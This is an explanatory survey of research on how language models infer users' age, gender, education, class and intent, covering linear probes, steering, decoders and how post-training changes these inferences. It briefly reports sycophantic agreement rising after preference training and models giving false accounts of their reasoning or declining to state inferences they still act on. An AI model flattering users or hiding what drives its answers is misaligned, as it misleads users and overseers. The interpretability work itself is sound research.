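# How post-training changes what language models infer about their users

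## What a user model is, and how a language model becomes an assistant

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. When someone writes to an assistant, the model also guesses things about the writer, such as their age, gender, education, expertise, mood or intent. These guesses can change the answer even if neither the user nor the assistant mentions them.

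*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization Transluce, describes a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, although the user never named a country. The paper gives two reasons for calling this an inference about the user. First, the model's answers are consistent with each other, since it also answers "Paris" when asked about "the capital". Second, the answers depend on the cue. If the user mentions the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo instead, the answers assume the country is Japan. The inference can still be wrong, because Americans on holiday also mention the Eiffel Tower.

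Researchers call the collection of such guesses a user model. It includes everything a language model's internal numbers represent about the person it is talking to, whether true or not. Words like "guess" and "belief" are shorthand here for numerical states that researchers can read and alter, and are not meant as claims about consciousness.

Developers first train a network to predict text, which yields a base model. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. It could change the user model itself or only how the assistant uses it. Few studies have compared what the same model infers about its users' traits before and after post-training. Much of the evidence comes from studies of finished chat models or of related questions, such as whether a model can tell that an AI wrote a text.

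### Why predicting text rewards guesses about the writer

Training text rarely includes a description of its author, but who the author is affects what comes next. The text after a question about a drug dose depends on whether a nurse or a worried parent is writing.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a tiny world to show the consequence. Three types of author write an encyclopedia. A-types believe one set of statements, B-types believe a different set, and O-types believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has one author and lists ten statements that the author believes. The best prediction of the next statement is then a weighted average over authors:

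P(next statement | text so far) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next statement | author)

The first factor is a guess about who is writing. Suppose the two sets are the same size and do not overlap. Each statement from set A is then twice as likely to come from an A-type as from an O-type, so after five such statements the odds are 32 to 1 in favor of an A-type.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, with no author labels. A simple classifier given the network's internal state at the fifth statement identified the author type with 98% accuracy, about the best that five statements allow under the assumptions above. Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, and the network produced A-type text 89% of the time, which shows that the information about the author in its state affected its output.

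Human writers are harder to classify. In 2024 researchers gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, about 300 words at a time from essays people wrote for the dating site OKCupid in 2012, and asked it to classify each writer. It got gender right for 86% of the writers, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 50%. It scored 79% against 56% for college education, and 82% against 60% for ethnicity. For sexual orientation it did worse than the simple rule, with 67% against 93%. Removing essays with words that indicate the writer's gender lowered accuracy on gender from 90% to 88%, so those words explained little of the result.

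GPT-3.5 had already been through post-training, though, and the researchers asked it directly. Their figures show a finished chat model's answers about a quoted text's author, but don't show what its base model had inferred. The researchers suspected that post-training gives the current user a special role, distinct from that of authors in general.

Current models can identify the person who wrote a text, not just broad categories that person belongs to. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. The model named the reviewer behind 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a machine learning conference, and the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing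 the model had probably seen in pretraining, the text-prediction phase.

### Reading and changing a model's internal states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical model. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that many of the studies use, each list has 4,096 entries. A token's list can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so a user's message can affect the answer only by passing information forward through these lists.

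Most researchers read the activations from what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer reads the current list, computes something, and adds its result back in:

new list = old list + the layer's contribution

The residual stream is the sum of the original token's numbers and everything the layers have added so far. Information that one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

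A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a trait from a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and a probe for programming expertise has weights 2 and −1. The activation (3, 1) scores 2×3 − 1 = 5, which is above zero, so the probe's output is "expert". The activation (0, 1) scores −1, so the output is "novice". The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues) found such directions for user traits in several open chatbots.

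Training on prediction alone can produce such linear structure. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking text while pushing its activations in one of eight directions, occasionally switching direction. Jerpelea then trained a small network from scratch on only this text, and it learned to track the hidden direction. A linear readout of its residual stream identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for chance and 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) had reported the same kind of tracking in networks trained on artificial sequences. A person is much more complex than a hidden direction, but training on prediction favors tracking both for the same reason.

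Researchers can check a probe against a text baseline, which is how well the wording alone predicts the trait, without the language model. If a word-counting program can tell students from professors as well as the probe can, the probe may only be picking up the words. Laubrock (2026) ran this comparison in *Represented but misread*, using German texts written by humans and by AI. The probes separated the two kinds well, and so did classifiers that saw only short sequences of words.

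A successful probe also doesn't show whether the trait affects the answer. Researchers test that by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. They usually find the vector by subtracting the average activation for one group of users from the average for another. In the toy example, adding (−3, 0) turns the "expert" activation into the "novice" one. If the model then explains what a loop is, which it would otherwise have skipped, the direction affects the output. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which changing the inferred income from middle to low moves travel recommendations toward cheaper options. Steering also needs a control, because adding any vector can disturb a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, random vectors of matched size changed 13% of answers to multiple-choice questions about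 the user.

Some researchers replace the probe with a decoder, a second language model trained to answer questions about the first one's activations. They can ask it questions in plain words, such as what the first model assumes about the user's nationality.

### The stages of post-training

A base model can already play an assistant to some extent. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that developers can give it a transcript in which a helpful assistant answers a user, and let it continue the assistant's part. The model is still only predicting what such a character would write. Post-training changes the network's parameters so that the helpful character appears reliably. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think of this as refining one of the many characters a base model can simulate.

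The first stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT. Developers collect example conversations with good answers and raise the probability that the model assigns to each word of those answers. For a message such as "it says list index out of range, what did i do??", the model is given one answer to imitate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, describes the model as learning to produce answers in the right shape at this stage.

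Preference training comes next, and its signal is a comparison. One candidate answer to the confused programmer is a single corrected line, another explains how list positions work, and a judge picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, people rank several answers from the instruction-tuned model, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then adjust the language model to maximize

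expected reward − β × distance from the earlier model

The second term, weighted by β, usually keeps the model from drifting far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses less compute and needs no separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the earlier model as the reference.

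During RLHF, a judge may well prefer a longer explanation for a beginner and a single line for an expert, so a model can get a higher reward by working out who is asking. Choi and colleagues argue that RLHF naturally leads language models to form user models for this reason.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Mellum2's developers preferred this to RLHF because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous check, so they could avoid a noisy reward model. A test suite's result doesn't depend on who asked for the code, so this training would seem to give a model less reason to infer anything about the user, though that is an argument from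 the training setup and not a measurement.

In practice, some developers skip preference training when they build reasoning models, and many repeat the loop. To find out what each stage does, researchers need the model versions from between the stages, which companies seldom release. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release that includes these versions and the data for each stage, so researchers can attribute a change to a particular stage. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the final stage.

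### What is true of the user, what the model infers, and what it will say

In the earlier example of the American on holiday, the user's real trait is that she lives in the United States. The model's belief is that she lives in France, which shows in the euro rate. If she asks where she lives, the model's statement may be that it has no way of knowing. All three can differ, so an "accuracy" figure means little unless we know which one the researchers scored against. Holmov and colleagues take the belief as their target, since a model acts on who it takes the user to be. Some researchers infer the belief from answers that take a trait for granted. Choi and colleagues call a belief inferred this way a revealed belief.

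An inference can also be present in a model in three senses. It is encoded if someone can read it from the activations, stated if the model's output will include it, and used if it changes the answer. In the holiday example, the model uses the country but does not state it if it responds that it doesn't know.

Laubrock's experiment shows that a model can encode information that its answers don't reflect. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts had a human or an AI author. Probes found the information in the activations, but the models' own answers failed to separate the two kinds of text and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity, the distance between the two kinds of text in standard deviations, by an average of 0.34. It had the opposite effect on another task, judging whether statements with and without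 "not" were true. Probes read the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. Neither task concerns a trait of the user, but together they show that post-training can change what a model states much more than what it encodes, making its answers either better or worse.

### Four ways post-training could act

Post-training might make the model's inferences match users' real traits more often. It could change how much of the evidence in a message the network extracts, but it cannot add evidence, because the message contains the same words whichever version of the model processes it.

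Post-training might instead make the inferences easier to read, which is easy to mistake for a gain in accuracy. Suppose a linear probe gets users' education right 70% of the time in a base model and 80% of the time after post-training. The post-trained model may infer more, or both models may hold the same information, which post-training has gathered along one direction where a linear probe can find it. A more flexible classifier that scores 80% on both models would favor the second explanation. But a flexible classifier can also infer education itself from traces of the wording, which makes the text baseline even more important.

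Post-training could also change how a model uses its inference about the user without changing the inference itself. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten families of open models through the stages of training and measured how far replies matched a user's variety of English. On their scale, 1 means that replies to two versions of a request differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means that the replies do not differ at all. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2's score for British spelling fell from 0.17 as a base model to 0.06 after DPO. The DPO version could still write in a user's variety when asked, producing features of African American English at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% in its ordinary replies. The study examined only outputs and their probabilities, so it does not show whether the model's activations still registered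 the user's variety as clearly as before.

The fourth possibility is that post-training makes a model disclose less of what it infers about the user. An assistant might decline to guess a user's gender, for example, while its advice on what to wear to a wedding still depends on such a guess. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B directly about its users, it tended to do worse on gender than on other traits, and they suggest this is because gender is more controversial to state. They tested only the post-trained version, so their result doesn't show whether post-training made the model reticent.

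## Reading age, gender, education and class with linear probes

In languages with masculine and feminine words for "you", a chatbot's choice of word reveals its guess about the user's gender, but in English the guess usually stays hidden. Asking the model is unreliable, because language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer. Chen and colleagues at Harvard instead looked for the guesses in the model's activations. Their first results, in 2024, came from Llama-2-Chat-13B, a Meta chatbot that had already been through instruction tuning and RLHF.

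### From role-played users to probes

Training a probe requires conversations labeled with the user's traits, but few real conversations include the user's age or income. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with an assigned trait, producing between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per trait. The traits were age (child, adolescent, adult or older adult), education (some schooling, high school, or college or more), socioeconomic status (lower, middle or upper) and gender (male or female). They initially included a non-binary category but dropped it because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers mixed up gender identity with sexual orientation.

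A probe of this kind turns an activation x into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The product w · x is the weighted sum described earlier, and σ converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1. In the toy example with weights (2, −1) and b = 0, the activation (3, 1) scored 5, which becomes a 99.3% probability that the user is an expert. The activation (0, 1) scored −1, which becomes 27%. For a trait with several categories, each category has its own weights, and the probe predicts the category with the highest score.

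The researchers trained probes at two points in the conversation. For the reading probes, they first added a prompt asking about the user's trait, and these probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. The control probes used activations from the end of the user's own message, without the added prompt, and were right 91% to 96% of the time. The added prompt may lead the model to infer a trait it otherwise wouldn't, so the control probes probably better reflect what the model has computed when it starts an ordinary answer.

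The name "control probe" comes from their second job, which is steering. The researchers moved the activations along the probe's weights:

new x = x + α × w

Here α sets the strength and direction of the push. In the toy example, α = −1.5 turns (3, 1) into (0, 2.5), and the probability of "expert" drops from 99.3% to about 8%. The group also built a dashboard that shows users these readings and lets them change the values, and tested it with volunteers.

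### Does the model use what the probe reads?

In their 2025 follow-up, Chen and colleagues extended the work to several open chat models and organized it as a causal mediation analysis, which separately tests each link between a cause and its effect. Here, the first link runs from the user's trait to the model's activations, and the second from the activations to the answer.

They tested the link from trait to activations with the probes, which accurately separated the role-played users. They also deleted single words from a user's message and measured how much the probe's prediction changed, which shows how much each word contributes to the prediction.

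To test whether the activations affect the answers, the researchers steered the models and collected replies to 120 user requests. The replies changed dramatically in every model tested. Steering had the same effects as stating the trait in the prompt, and a random disturbance would be unlikely to reproduce what happens when a user writes "I'm 70". As the researchers gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the model suggested shifted in small steps.

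Probes trained only on role-played conversations predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit users from their comments with 89.5% accuracy.

### Word counts do as well

The accuracy figures mean less than they seem to. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on the same role-played conversations without using a language model. Its only input was how often each word, word pair and short string of letters appeared, with common ones counting for less.

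| Trait | Most common category | Reading probe | Control probe | Word counts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% (97–99%) |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% (89–94%) |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% (96–98%) |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% (95–98%) |

Every reading probe scores within the interval for the word-count classifier, and every control probe scores below that classifier's score. The classifier did about as well with only the user's side of the conversation, so the cues are in what the role-played users wrote. This is not surprising, since GPT-3.5 can easily play an older adult by mentioning retirement or grandchildren.

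Garg proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is what simple features of the input already achieve, and the ceiling is the best that anyone could do with the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe recovers this share of it:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, the reading probe scored 0.94 and the floor is 0.92. The true ceiling is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1. The probe's share of the headroom is then (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25. But the floor is only an estimate, and the share would be 45% if the floor were really 0.89 and zero if it were 0.94. With so little headroom, the share is nearly meaningless, so Garg compares the scores directly instead.

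The same method supports some other claims about what language models represent, such as an earlier report that Llama-2 models represent the locations of places around the world. The spelling of a place's name explains 61% of the variation in location, and a probe on the largest model explained 91%, so it recovered (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 77% of the headroom. A name such as "Iowa's Dallas County" reveals part of the location, but most of the rest must have come from what the model learned in training.

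A probe can beat the floor even if the model's activations contain no more information about a particular user than the text does. The floor measures only how much a simple program can learn from the wording, using the same training examples as the probe. A language model can do better because it can also use what the words imply, for instance that someone asking how to defer a student loan is probably not a child. In the role-played conversations, the simple program is already so accurate that such knowledge can add almost nothing.

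Garg also trained the word-count classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Accuracy fell to 90% for socioeconomic status, 88% for age and 76% for gender, and Garg concludes that the classifier relies partly on the writing style of the model that played the user. This is doubtful for gender, because a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached only 77%, so those conversations may contain weaker signs of gender. The same test gave 97% for socioeconomic status, so the drop to 90% there looks like a difference in style. If probes on the activations lost less accuracy than word counts when tested on the other model's conversations, that would be evidence for a user model, but the published probe scores cover only the two sources mixed together.

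### What survives the objection

Garg concludes only that the accuracies don't show whether the model represents its user's traits. In the mediation analysis, the objection weakens the evidence for the link from the user's trait to the activations. The word deletions don't answer the objection, because deleting "grandchildren" would also change the prediction of a classifier that only counts words.

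The steering results are unaffected because they don't depend on the probe's accuracy. If pushing the activations toward "older adult" changes the answers in the same way as stating an age, then the model has an internal state that works like information about the user's age, which a word counter doesn't have.

Steering shows what happens when researchers set the state to a chosen value, but not how often the model sets that value itself in ordinary conversations, or whether it does so for the right people. A direction learned from role-play may also capture more than the intended trait. The direction for "child" could combine youth with short sentences and questions about homework, and any of these might change an answer.

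Gender can easily be bundled with writing style. *It's How You Ask* (2026) describes probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, using messages that ended with a signed name. The probes could tell a writing style associated with women from one associated with men 98.8% of the time, but they identified the gender of the name only 71.7% of the time. A direction that researchers label "gender" could therefore be largely style, and would then misclassify people whose style is more typical of another gender.

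The Reddit result is harder to dismiss, because nobody had instructed those people to sound like women or men and the probes had never seen a Reddit comment in training. Still, the 89.5% accuracy needs to be compared with its own text baseline. In *PANDORA Talks*, Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (2020) trained a word-count classifier on the comments of about 20,000 Reddit users. It predicted the gender of 3,084 users from a separate dataset with 89.3% accuracy, compared with 57% for always answering "male". It misclassified 14.4% of women and 8.1% of men, and the misclassified women were more likely to have reported a "thinking" rather than a "feeling" personality type. So a classifier that uses only word counts can reach about the same accuracy on Reddit, partly by relying on stereotypical style.

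The two figures are not directly comparable, though. The word counter was trained on Reddit itself, with more than a thousand comments per user, while the probes were trained on role-played conversations and then applied to Reddit. A fair test would train a word counter on the same role-played conversations and apply it to the same Reddit comments. If it scored 70%, say, the probes would have found something about gender that holds across very different kinds of text, which would be good evidence that the model itself represents it. Without that comparison, the Reddit result is only suggestive.

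### Real conversations are much harder

Role-played users reveal their traits because they are instructed to, while real users mostly want something else, such as a recipe or an argument about politics. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can still infer the traits of real users. It used two datasets whose participants had reported their own traits. PRISM has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States. Participants very rarely mentioned their traits outright in the conversations.

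The researchers trained probes on the last-token activations from every layer of two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. They scored the probes with macro F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of its members that the probe identifies with the share of the probe's assignments to that category that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores, giving each category equal weight, which matters when one group is much larger than the others. If 80% of users are native speakers, a program that always predicts "native speaker" is right 80% of the time but has a macro F1 of only 0.44.

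The best probes reached about 0.4 when they had to choose among all the categories. The researchers also tried an easier task, choosing between two contrasting groups of equal size, such as people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over. The best probes reached about 0.7 on this task, where random guessing would score about 0.5. In some of the later layers, the probes beat both random guessing and always guessing the most common category for every trait except education in PRISM, when the probe had to choose among all the levels. English proficiency was the easiest trait to recover, perhaps because it shows in writing on any subject.

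Asking a model directly worked no better. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave the PRISM conversations to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, with reasoning switched off, and had it choose a category for each of seven traits. It did better than always choosing the most common category on only two traits, English proficiency (70% against 59%) and gender (59% against 50%). On education it scored 33% against 60%. Kimi chose common categories too often and never classified anyone as 55 or older.

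A low probe score is as ambiguous as a high one. Low scores outside the laboratory may reflect a lower ceiling rather than the loss of the user models found in the earlier experiments. Garg demonstrates this with a small network trained to combine the results of simulated studies, a task for which the floor and the ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the data became noisier, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which could be mistaken for a worse representation. But the ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor had risen only from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the network was using the noisier data about as well as it had used the cleaner data.

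Real conversations may be poorer data in the same sense. A question about quantum physics is little evidence of whether the person asking is married. In about 20,000 of the Community Alignment conversations, participants started from a prompt that someone else had written. Nobody knows how well an ideal reader would do on these texts, so the low scores could mean that the models infer little or that there is little to infer. Both probed models are also small, and a model such as Claude Fable 5.2, which can often identify a very active Reddit user from one comment, might infer more from the same conversations.

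The probes may have recovered even this small amount by detecting the topic of conversation. In PRISM, younger users talk about job searches more often than older users do, and women talk about travel more often than men do. A probe that detected only the topic could therefore beat random guessing and always choosing the most common category, which are weak baselines because they ignore the text.

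The topic of a conversation also explains much of the variation in the models' answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salary, health, law, politics and government benefits to the end of the conversations. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, but the averages for any two demographic groups differed by at most $883. Gemma's salary recommendations for two users from the same group differed by $1,483 on average if they had discussed the same topic, and by $1,677 if they had not. Being from different groups added at most $25 to either figure. Younger users got slightly lower recommendations on average because they more often discussed job searches, which led to lower recommended salaries. The model can produce that pattern without representing anyone's age.

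### What a high score would have to beat

A high probe score shows that a weighted sum of the activations can sort a particular set of conversations by a trait. The score is weaker evidence that the model has inferred the trait if the wording alone is enough to sort them. The clearest test uses text whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests this for the abilities a query calls for, not for a user trait. On 220 queries with misleading wording, probes on Llama-3.1-8B were right 79% of the time, and three classifiers given only the text were right about 62% of the time. A test for user traits could have professors write in teenage slang while asking questions that only a specialist would think of. If a probe still identified the professors and a word counter did not, wording would be much less likely to explain the probe's success.

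These researchers probed only post-trained models, so their results can't show what post-training changed. The role-played conversations are also poorly suited to detecting a change, because word counts alone identify age in them with 98% accuracy. A base model and its chat version could both score near the maximum even if one were much better at inferring age from subtle evidence. A useful comparison needs conversations in which word counts predict a trait poorly but the other evidence is enough to infer it accurately.

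A probe also needs the right labels. These probes learned to predict the trait a role-player was assigned or a participant reported, regardless of what the model inferred. Some researchers now train probes on the model's own inferences instead.

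## Reading what the model believes instead of who the user is

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to wear to a wedding, and it recommends a suit and tie because it has inferred that she is a man. A probe trained on users' real genders would be correct if it output "female", but researchers who relied on that output would mispredict the chatbot's advice. To explain or predict what a model does, researchers need to know what it believes about the user, even when that belief is false.

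If a model correctly infers the gender of 60 out of 100 users, a probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly will score only 60% against the users' real genders. A probe that scored 80% would be misreading the model's beliefs about at least 20 of the users.

### Inferring beliefs from answers

Choi and colleagues at Transluce find a model's revealed belief by asking follow-up questions, such as where to renew a driver's license, that the model can hardly answer without assuming something about the user. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then reads each answer and picks the value of the trait that the answer assumes, or "none of the above". It does this several times with the options shuffled, and the revealed belief is the average of its probabilities.

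A follow-up question can also create the belief it is supposed to reveal. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1 to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. Two other requests worked better for gender, one for a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user and one for the user's obituary. The researchers kept a conversation only if both responses gave the same gender. They found no usable requests for the other traits in PRISM, the collection of real conversations, or for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. On real conversations, they could therefore measure revealed beliefs only about gender and only in the smaller model.

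### A decoder trained on revealed beliefs

To get enough training data, Choi and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called SynthSys. Each example pairs a system prompt, which is an instruction the user doesn't see, with a question from the user. In one example, the system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The dataset covers 80 traits with 3 to 20 values each.

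The researchers kept an example only if the model's revealed belief matched the intended value and the model favored that value more than it did without the system prompt. Without the second condition, "USA" would often count as an inference when it was only the model's default. About a fifth of the candidates met both conditions for Llama-3.1-8B and a quarter for the 70B model, leaving 78,964 and 109,514 examples.

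The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study, with a small set of extra weights to train. It receives the model's activations from the user's question and a separate question about the trait. Training rewards it for giving the revealed belief. The researchers left out the activations from the system prompt, so the decoder has to rely on what the model carried forward into its activations from the user's question.

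They then tested whether the decoder's answer matches the revealed belief (consistency) and whether edits to the activations that change the decoder's answer also change the model's behavior (control).

On PRISM, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B named participants' real gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. A linear probe trained to predict participants' real gender matched that belief less often, even though its training data came from PRISM. The gap between 61% and 73% is what we would expect if the decoder reads the model's guesses, including the wrong ones. But a decoder that always named the gender the model assumes most often might also score well, so the 73% should be compared with that baseline too.

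For the 70B model, the researchers could score the decoder only against users' real gender. The decoder was right 47% of the time, while asking the model directly gave the right answer 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with a multiple-choice one. Random guessing would score well above 6%, so the model was probably avoiding "male" and "female" altogether. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, but two models are weak evidence for a trend. The 47% is also hard to interpret, because always naming the most common gender would score about 50% on PRISM, and a low score could mean either that the decoder misread the model or that the model misjudged the users.

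A decoder might also succeed without reading any belief. If it can reconstruct the conversation from the activations, it can guess about the user from that text, and a copy of the same model would usually reach the same guess. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested decoders of this type on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Given only the text, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64% on average, the same as the decoder that read its activations. When a decoder's weights held facts that the weights of the model under study did not, the decoder often answered from its own weights. A decoder that guessed from the reconstructed text would also match the revealed belief, so a match doesn't show that the decoder read the belief. A better test is to change the activations while keeping the text the same.

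### Steering through the decoder

Choi and colleagues steered the model by choosing the answers they wanted the decoder to give. To change the model's belief about the user's country from Switzerland to Lebanon, for instance, they wrote ten questions and answers that place the user in Lebanon. They adjusted the model's activations in 20 small steps to make the decoder more likely to give those answers, then put the adjusted activations back into the model and looked at what it assumed about the user.

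The researchers compared a decoder given only layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with one given the residual stream at every layer. Neither was clearly better at reading traits. But when they steered through the layer-15 decoder, the model's behavior changed much less than the decoder's answer did. Steering through the all-layer decoder changed both the answer and the behavior.

One likely reason the edit at layer 15 failed to steer the model is that each word of a reply can draw on the user's message at every layer, so the original trait is still available from the layers below. The adjustment may also find numbers that change the decoder's answer but have little effect on the model. Access to every layer was not enough by itself, because a third decoder, which read the signals each layer passes between words instead of the residual stream, read traits about as well as the others but still could not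 steer the model.

The researchers also edited the model without using the decoder. They looked for the neurons that most influenced which country the model assumed, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they increased the activity of the France neurons, the model's answers shifted toward France and the decoder's answers followed fairly closely, although it had never been trained on such edits. The layer-15 decoder did as well as the all-layer one in this test. This is the best evidence that the decoder tracks the model's own state, because a decoder that simply recovered the user's words should not have changed its answer.

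### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues combined reading and steering in one training goal. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses two copies of a chat model, both frozen during training. The teacher copy processes a conversation, while the student copy gets only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether the user's intent is "good-faith" or "abusive". Without the conversation, the student could give only a default answer.

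Everything the student learns about the conversation has to pass through a bottleneck of 128 numbers. A trainable map A produces them from the 4,096 numbers in the teacher's activation at the last word, and a second map B writes them into the student:

v = A × teacher's activation

new student activation = old student activation + B × v

The student should give the same answer that the model gives when it has both the conversation and the question. Training adjusts A and B to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities q are from the model's probabilities p:

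KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Suppose the model, with the conversation in its context, assigns 80% to "female" and 20% to "male". If the student assigns 50% to each, the KL is 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19. If the student also assigns 80% and 20%, the KL is zero. The model's own probabilities serve as the labels, so nobody has to label the users.

Unlike Transluce's revealed beliefs, these guesses are stated. A forced choice may lead a model to make a guess it would not otherwise have made. The wording and order of the options also affected the answers. On average, 72% to 78% of the versions of a question agreed with the most common answer. But the method can cover many more traits on real conversations. Holmov and colleagues used 13, including gender, continent, income, political orientation and trust in AI. They trained on about 27,000 ordinary conversations and 31,000 adversarial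 prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards.

The 128 numbers kept most of what a linear probe could read from the full activation. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes for the model's guesses reached a macro F1 of 0.67 on the 128 numbers and 0.70 on all 4,096. The larger difference was in steering. The researchers computed the usual difference between group averages in the 128-number space and wrote it back through B. This is how often each method changed the model's answers about the targeted trait:

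| Model | Through the 128 numbers | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because B was trained to change answers to this kind of question. Replacing B with a random map made steering worse for 85 of 86 changes of belief in Llama. This shows that the training mattered, but not that it would help equally with ordinary requests. In a few examples, the steering also changed a film recommendation or the main character of a story. Refusals also depended partly on the intent the model attributed to the user.

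Steering one trait in Llama also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve, more than the 21% that ordinary steering achieved on its target trait. Some of this is reasonable, since a model that starts treating a user as poor may also revise its guess about their education. But some traits were barely separate. The directions for good intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and a conversational style had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. More than half the training texts were adversarial prompts, so this shared direction may mostly separate attacks from ordinary conversation, and a reading labeled "trust in AI" may have little to do with trust.

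Beliefs about place were harder to control in both studies. The model's behavior and the Transluce decoder's answers matched more closely when the researchers steered gender than when they steered country. Belief Self-Distillation changed the assumed continent only 18% of the time in Qwen and 32% in OLMo, but 75% in Llama. Holmov and colleagues point out that a method that moves users along a line between two groups is poorly suited to six continents.

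### The default user and the similarity between models

The 128 numbers varied little from user to user. Their cosine similarity with the average user's numbers was about 0.9 in all three models, which leaves about 20% of a typical vector's squared length to distinguish one user from another. When Holmov and colleagues ran their probes on the average, the predicted user in each model was a European man with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions. Only the prediction of good intentions had high confidence, at 98%.

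The researchers say this average depends on which conversations went into it. It also depends on how they ask, so it would be too simple to call it the user a model assumes when it has no information. Llama-3.1 wrote stories about a woman when Choi and colleagues asked for a story about the user, and it tended to assume the United States when they gave it no clue about the user's country. A model may have several defaults, and the task may determine which one it uses.

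The three models come from different developers, but they arranged users in similar ways. Holmov and colleagues scored this similarity from 0 to 1, with a high score meaning that two models place the same conversations close together and the same ones far apart. The score averaged 0.75 after they removed the average user, and it fell to 0.01 when they shuffled the conversations. They also rotated one model's user vectors to fit another's. When the two models had different beliefs about a user, the second model's probes recovered the first model's belief from the rotated vectors 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% after a random rotation.

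Part of the similarity may come from the texts themselves. Any two systems that can distinguish an attack from a cooking question will place those texts far apart, whether or not they represent the person who wrote them. Shuffling the conversations doesn't control for this, because it destroys every kind of match between the models. A useful control would compute the same score between a model's user vectors and simple word counts.

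### Why stated traits are a poor guide to inferred ones

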